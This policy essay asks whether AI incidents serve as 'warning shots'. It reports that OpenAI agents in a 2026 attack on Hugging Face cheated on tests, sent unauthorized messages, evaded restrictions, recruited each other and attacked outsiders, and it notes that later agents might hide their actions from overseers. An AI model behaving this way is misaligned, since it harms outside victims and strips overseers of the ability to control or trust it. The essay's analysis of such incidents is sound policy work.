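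An AI incident is of little use as a warning if nobody can find its cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, doubt that AI companies can. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare these companies with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, traced the fire to its probable causes and went on to land on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer can only retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

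OpenAI's investigation went better than that. The company could read the agents' reasoning and messages, and it searched its training records for similar behavior. Cheating and unauthorized messages had both become more common as training went on, and training had rewarded some of the cheating. A company can act on findings like these, but OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed, which is a much less specific explanation than a faulty wire. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so their investigation did not cover the weeks in which the behavior began.

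### What followed

OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the model, delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune. By early December, governments had responded as follows.

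| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress | Not passed |
| September | Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain | Not passed |
| September 29 | Safety accord between President Trump and six AI companies | Voluntary |
| November 9 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed by six countries and ten companies | Voluntary |
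| December 4 | Reported plan for formal EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Binding, under a 2024 law |

The American accord covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But the whole agreement is 308 words long, and David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" (Associated Press, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026). The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

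Europe could do more because it already had a law. On August 2, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. By October it had asked the major AI companies about their safety measures, and Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations could begin that month. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so it does not cover these tests.

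The most costly step a company took may have had little to do with the incidents. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days.

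In September, Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, had told Bloomberg that governments would probably do nothing "until the AI starts killing people", though he thought it would be much better to start sooner, Common Dreams reported. He was too pessimistic if he meant that literally, but by early December neither Washington nor Brussels had produced new binding rules on the most capable models.

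Others think there is still time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a conference in Dublin on October 14 that the incidents were "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet" (The Straits Times, *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*). He thought such incidents could become major within the next couple of years. At the same conference, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said companies should be legally required to report incidents.

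Some AI companies are preparing for a much worse incident. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's republication of an October 9 Axios article, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were privately rehearsing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, although OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Much of the planning was about educating members of Congress. The companies knew regulation could not pass yet but wanted to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

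If the insiders are right about the timing, Congress may already be late. Congress took 17 months to pass a long-debated oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Robinson says the time between generations of AI models is now "measured in weeks".

### Four California bills

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024 seems at first to support Jensen. The bill addressed catastrophes that had not happened. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and made them liable for certain disasters. Newsom wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but that any rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out large models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

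In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. By then parents had sued over the suicides of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown attached to a chatbot from Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The law requires companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

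The deaths surely helped the chatbot bill become law. The victims had names, grieving parents and saved conversations that anyone could read, so people could trace the deaths to a chatbot far more easily than they could trace a future catastrophe to a large model. But the deaths do not explain two other decisions Newsom made that autumn. He signed SB 53, which deals with much the same catastrophic dangers as SB 1047 but mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. And on the day he signed the chatbot law, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the companies could show that certain harms were not foreseeable.

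| | Milder rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers had died | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| Nobody had died | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

In these four cases, Newsom vetoed the stricter bills and signed the less strict ones, whether or not deaths had preceded them. Four decisions by one governor are too few to establish a rule, and the bills differed in other ways. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. An expert group that Newsom set up after his first veto had also recommended more openness from AI companies. Still, the comparison suggests that people who want early action on AI may get further by proposing a less strict bill than by waiting for a tragedy, though such a bill may not be enough to prevent one.

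### How much evidence to wait for

Newsom's demand for evidence was part of a wider dispute. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should base AI rules on a scientific understanding of the risks. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools. They also proposed working out in advance which policies should follow from particular findings.

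Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring strong evidence before regulating can protect a dangerous product from regulation. AI companies hold most of the relevant information and choose what to publish, so a lack of public evidence may be a poor guide to the danger. Tobacco companies called for more research as a way to delay rules. Casper and colleagues therefore think governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies document their models, let outsiders inspect them and report incidents.

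The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) similarly argues that even if existing safety tests were worthless, governments could still require companies to analyze their models and report the results, because better rules will need that information. Its case for going further is weaker. It compares AI to Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt although it had been quiet for more than a century. But even without a record of deaths, the geologists had good evidence, because they had recorded earthquakes and measured one side of the mountain bulging outward by about five feet a day.

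The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues agreed that policy should help produce evidence faster and that gaps in the evidence should not automatically excuse inaction. The remaining disagreement is mostly about restrictions, which are far more burdensome than reporting rules and so need stronger evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve so quickly that governments have to choose between acting on weak evidence, with measures that may prove useless or unnecessary, and waiting for strong evidence, by which time it may be too late to protect people. This is Collingridge's dilemma, but governments have much less time to act. The Hugging Face attack also shows that some of the evidence may exist before the public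 or the government can see it. OpenAI had signs of the problem in late May, but no rule had prompted it to share them.

### Why a warning shot may not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from warning shots. They argue that a system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will come from a weaker system. Its makers can then blame the weakness and promise that a smarter model will be safer, or they can blame whoever misused the weaker one. An incident in South Korea, which Axios also described, shows how the blame might fall on a user. A hacker allegedly used several AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The natural response is to make such tools harder to misuse, which would do little about agents that attack without instructions.

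Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to bad behavior from AIs, because each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last and so won't seem like news. They note that after Covid-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic.

Some of the pessimism about how the world responds to warning signs looks excessive after 2026. The response to earlier signs has been described as a collective shrug, but the Hugging Face attack led to bills, inquiries and changes inside OpenAI. The United States also stopped federal funding for the riskiest virus research in July 2026. That came six years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, however, and a response that slow would be of little use with AI.

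David Tan makes a different argument. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even a warning shot that everyone took seriously would not slow a race to build AI more capable than humans. In his model, two rivals can each deploy such a system. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the system is safe, D the loss that each rival suffers if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the average results are:

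Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

A rival decides whether to go first by subtracting the second line from the first, which gives πV − I. The harm from a disaster cancels out because both rivals suffer it no matter which of them caused it.

Suppose winning is worth 100, the chance of safety is one-half and deployment costs 10. The table shows the average results for a disaster in which each rival loses 200 and for one in which each loses 2,000. Tan's comparison does not include the last row.

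| | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −960 |
| Wait, and the other deploys | −100 | −1,000 |
| Wait, and the other also waits | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better than coming second by 40 in both columns, even though both rivals would be much better off if neither deployed anything. This remains true if the disaster is ten times worse.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the other side will deploy if you don't. If you are unsure, waiting is better with the smaller disaster as long as you think the chance that your rival will deploy is below 60 percent. With the larger disaster, that threshold rises to 96 percent. So if there is any real prospect of mutual restraint, a greater fear of disaster makes restraint more attractive. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that both sides can hold back when a disaster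 would hurt them more than going first would help them. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence about how bad a disaster would be, but it may instead be evidence about how likely one is, as the Hugging Face attack mostly was. If an incident convinced both rivals that the chance of safety was 10 percent rather than 50, the advantage of going first in the example would fall from 40 to zero.

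Fear can also speed up a race in his model. Suppose each rival believes its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the other's only 40 percent. The advantage of going first then rises to 60 with the smaller disaster and 240 with the larger one. This resembles Amodei's argument that careful people should build AI before careless ones do, which two rivals can both believe.

Tan does not think the race is hopeless, because governments could penalize only the side that deploys an unsafe system, or divide the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would remove the advantage of going first. He accepts that a warning shot could help if it were severe enough to prompt such measures, so his model is best read as an argument that alarm alone is not a remedy.

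Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so people have to learn about the risk from smaller incidents. These are informative only if weak AI systems fail in some of the same ways as strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. But individual steps towards a disaster can still be visible in weak systems. The OpenAI agents evaded restrictions, recruited each other and attacked outsiders while people could still stop them.

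### Harms that show early

Hanania is more hopeful. He argues that, outside medicine, the dangers of important new technologies have almost always appeared quickly. Cars, trains and airplanes began killing people almost as soon as they came into use. On this view, AI developers will find problems while the systems are still fairly weak and correct them as they go, as engineers did with earlier machines.

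American roads give this view some support. They show that a danger can be obvious from the start and still take decades to bring under control. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By 1966, when Congress passed the first major federal law on car safety, the rate had already fallen below six. But people were driving so much more that yearly deaths had risen from about 13,000 to about 51,000.

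Other dangers, such as leaded gasoline and CFCs, were less obvious, and the products were sold for decades before anyone could measure their harm to the public or the ozone layer. AI may cause both obvious and hidden harm. A break-in at another company is a distinct event that somebody can investigate. But Gomez and colleagues also cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. There is no single incident to investigate in that case, and without a baseline nobody can tell how much of the harm ChatGPT caused.

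The 2026 break-ins fit Hanania's pattern so far, since they came early, killed nobody and led companies to improve their tests. Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, studied agents that had left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. She is not sure that the next warning will be as clear, because later agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up what they find.
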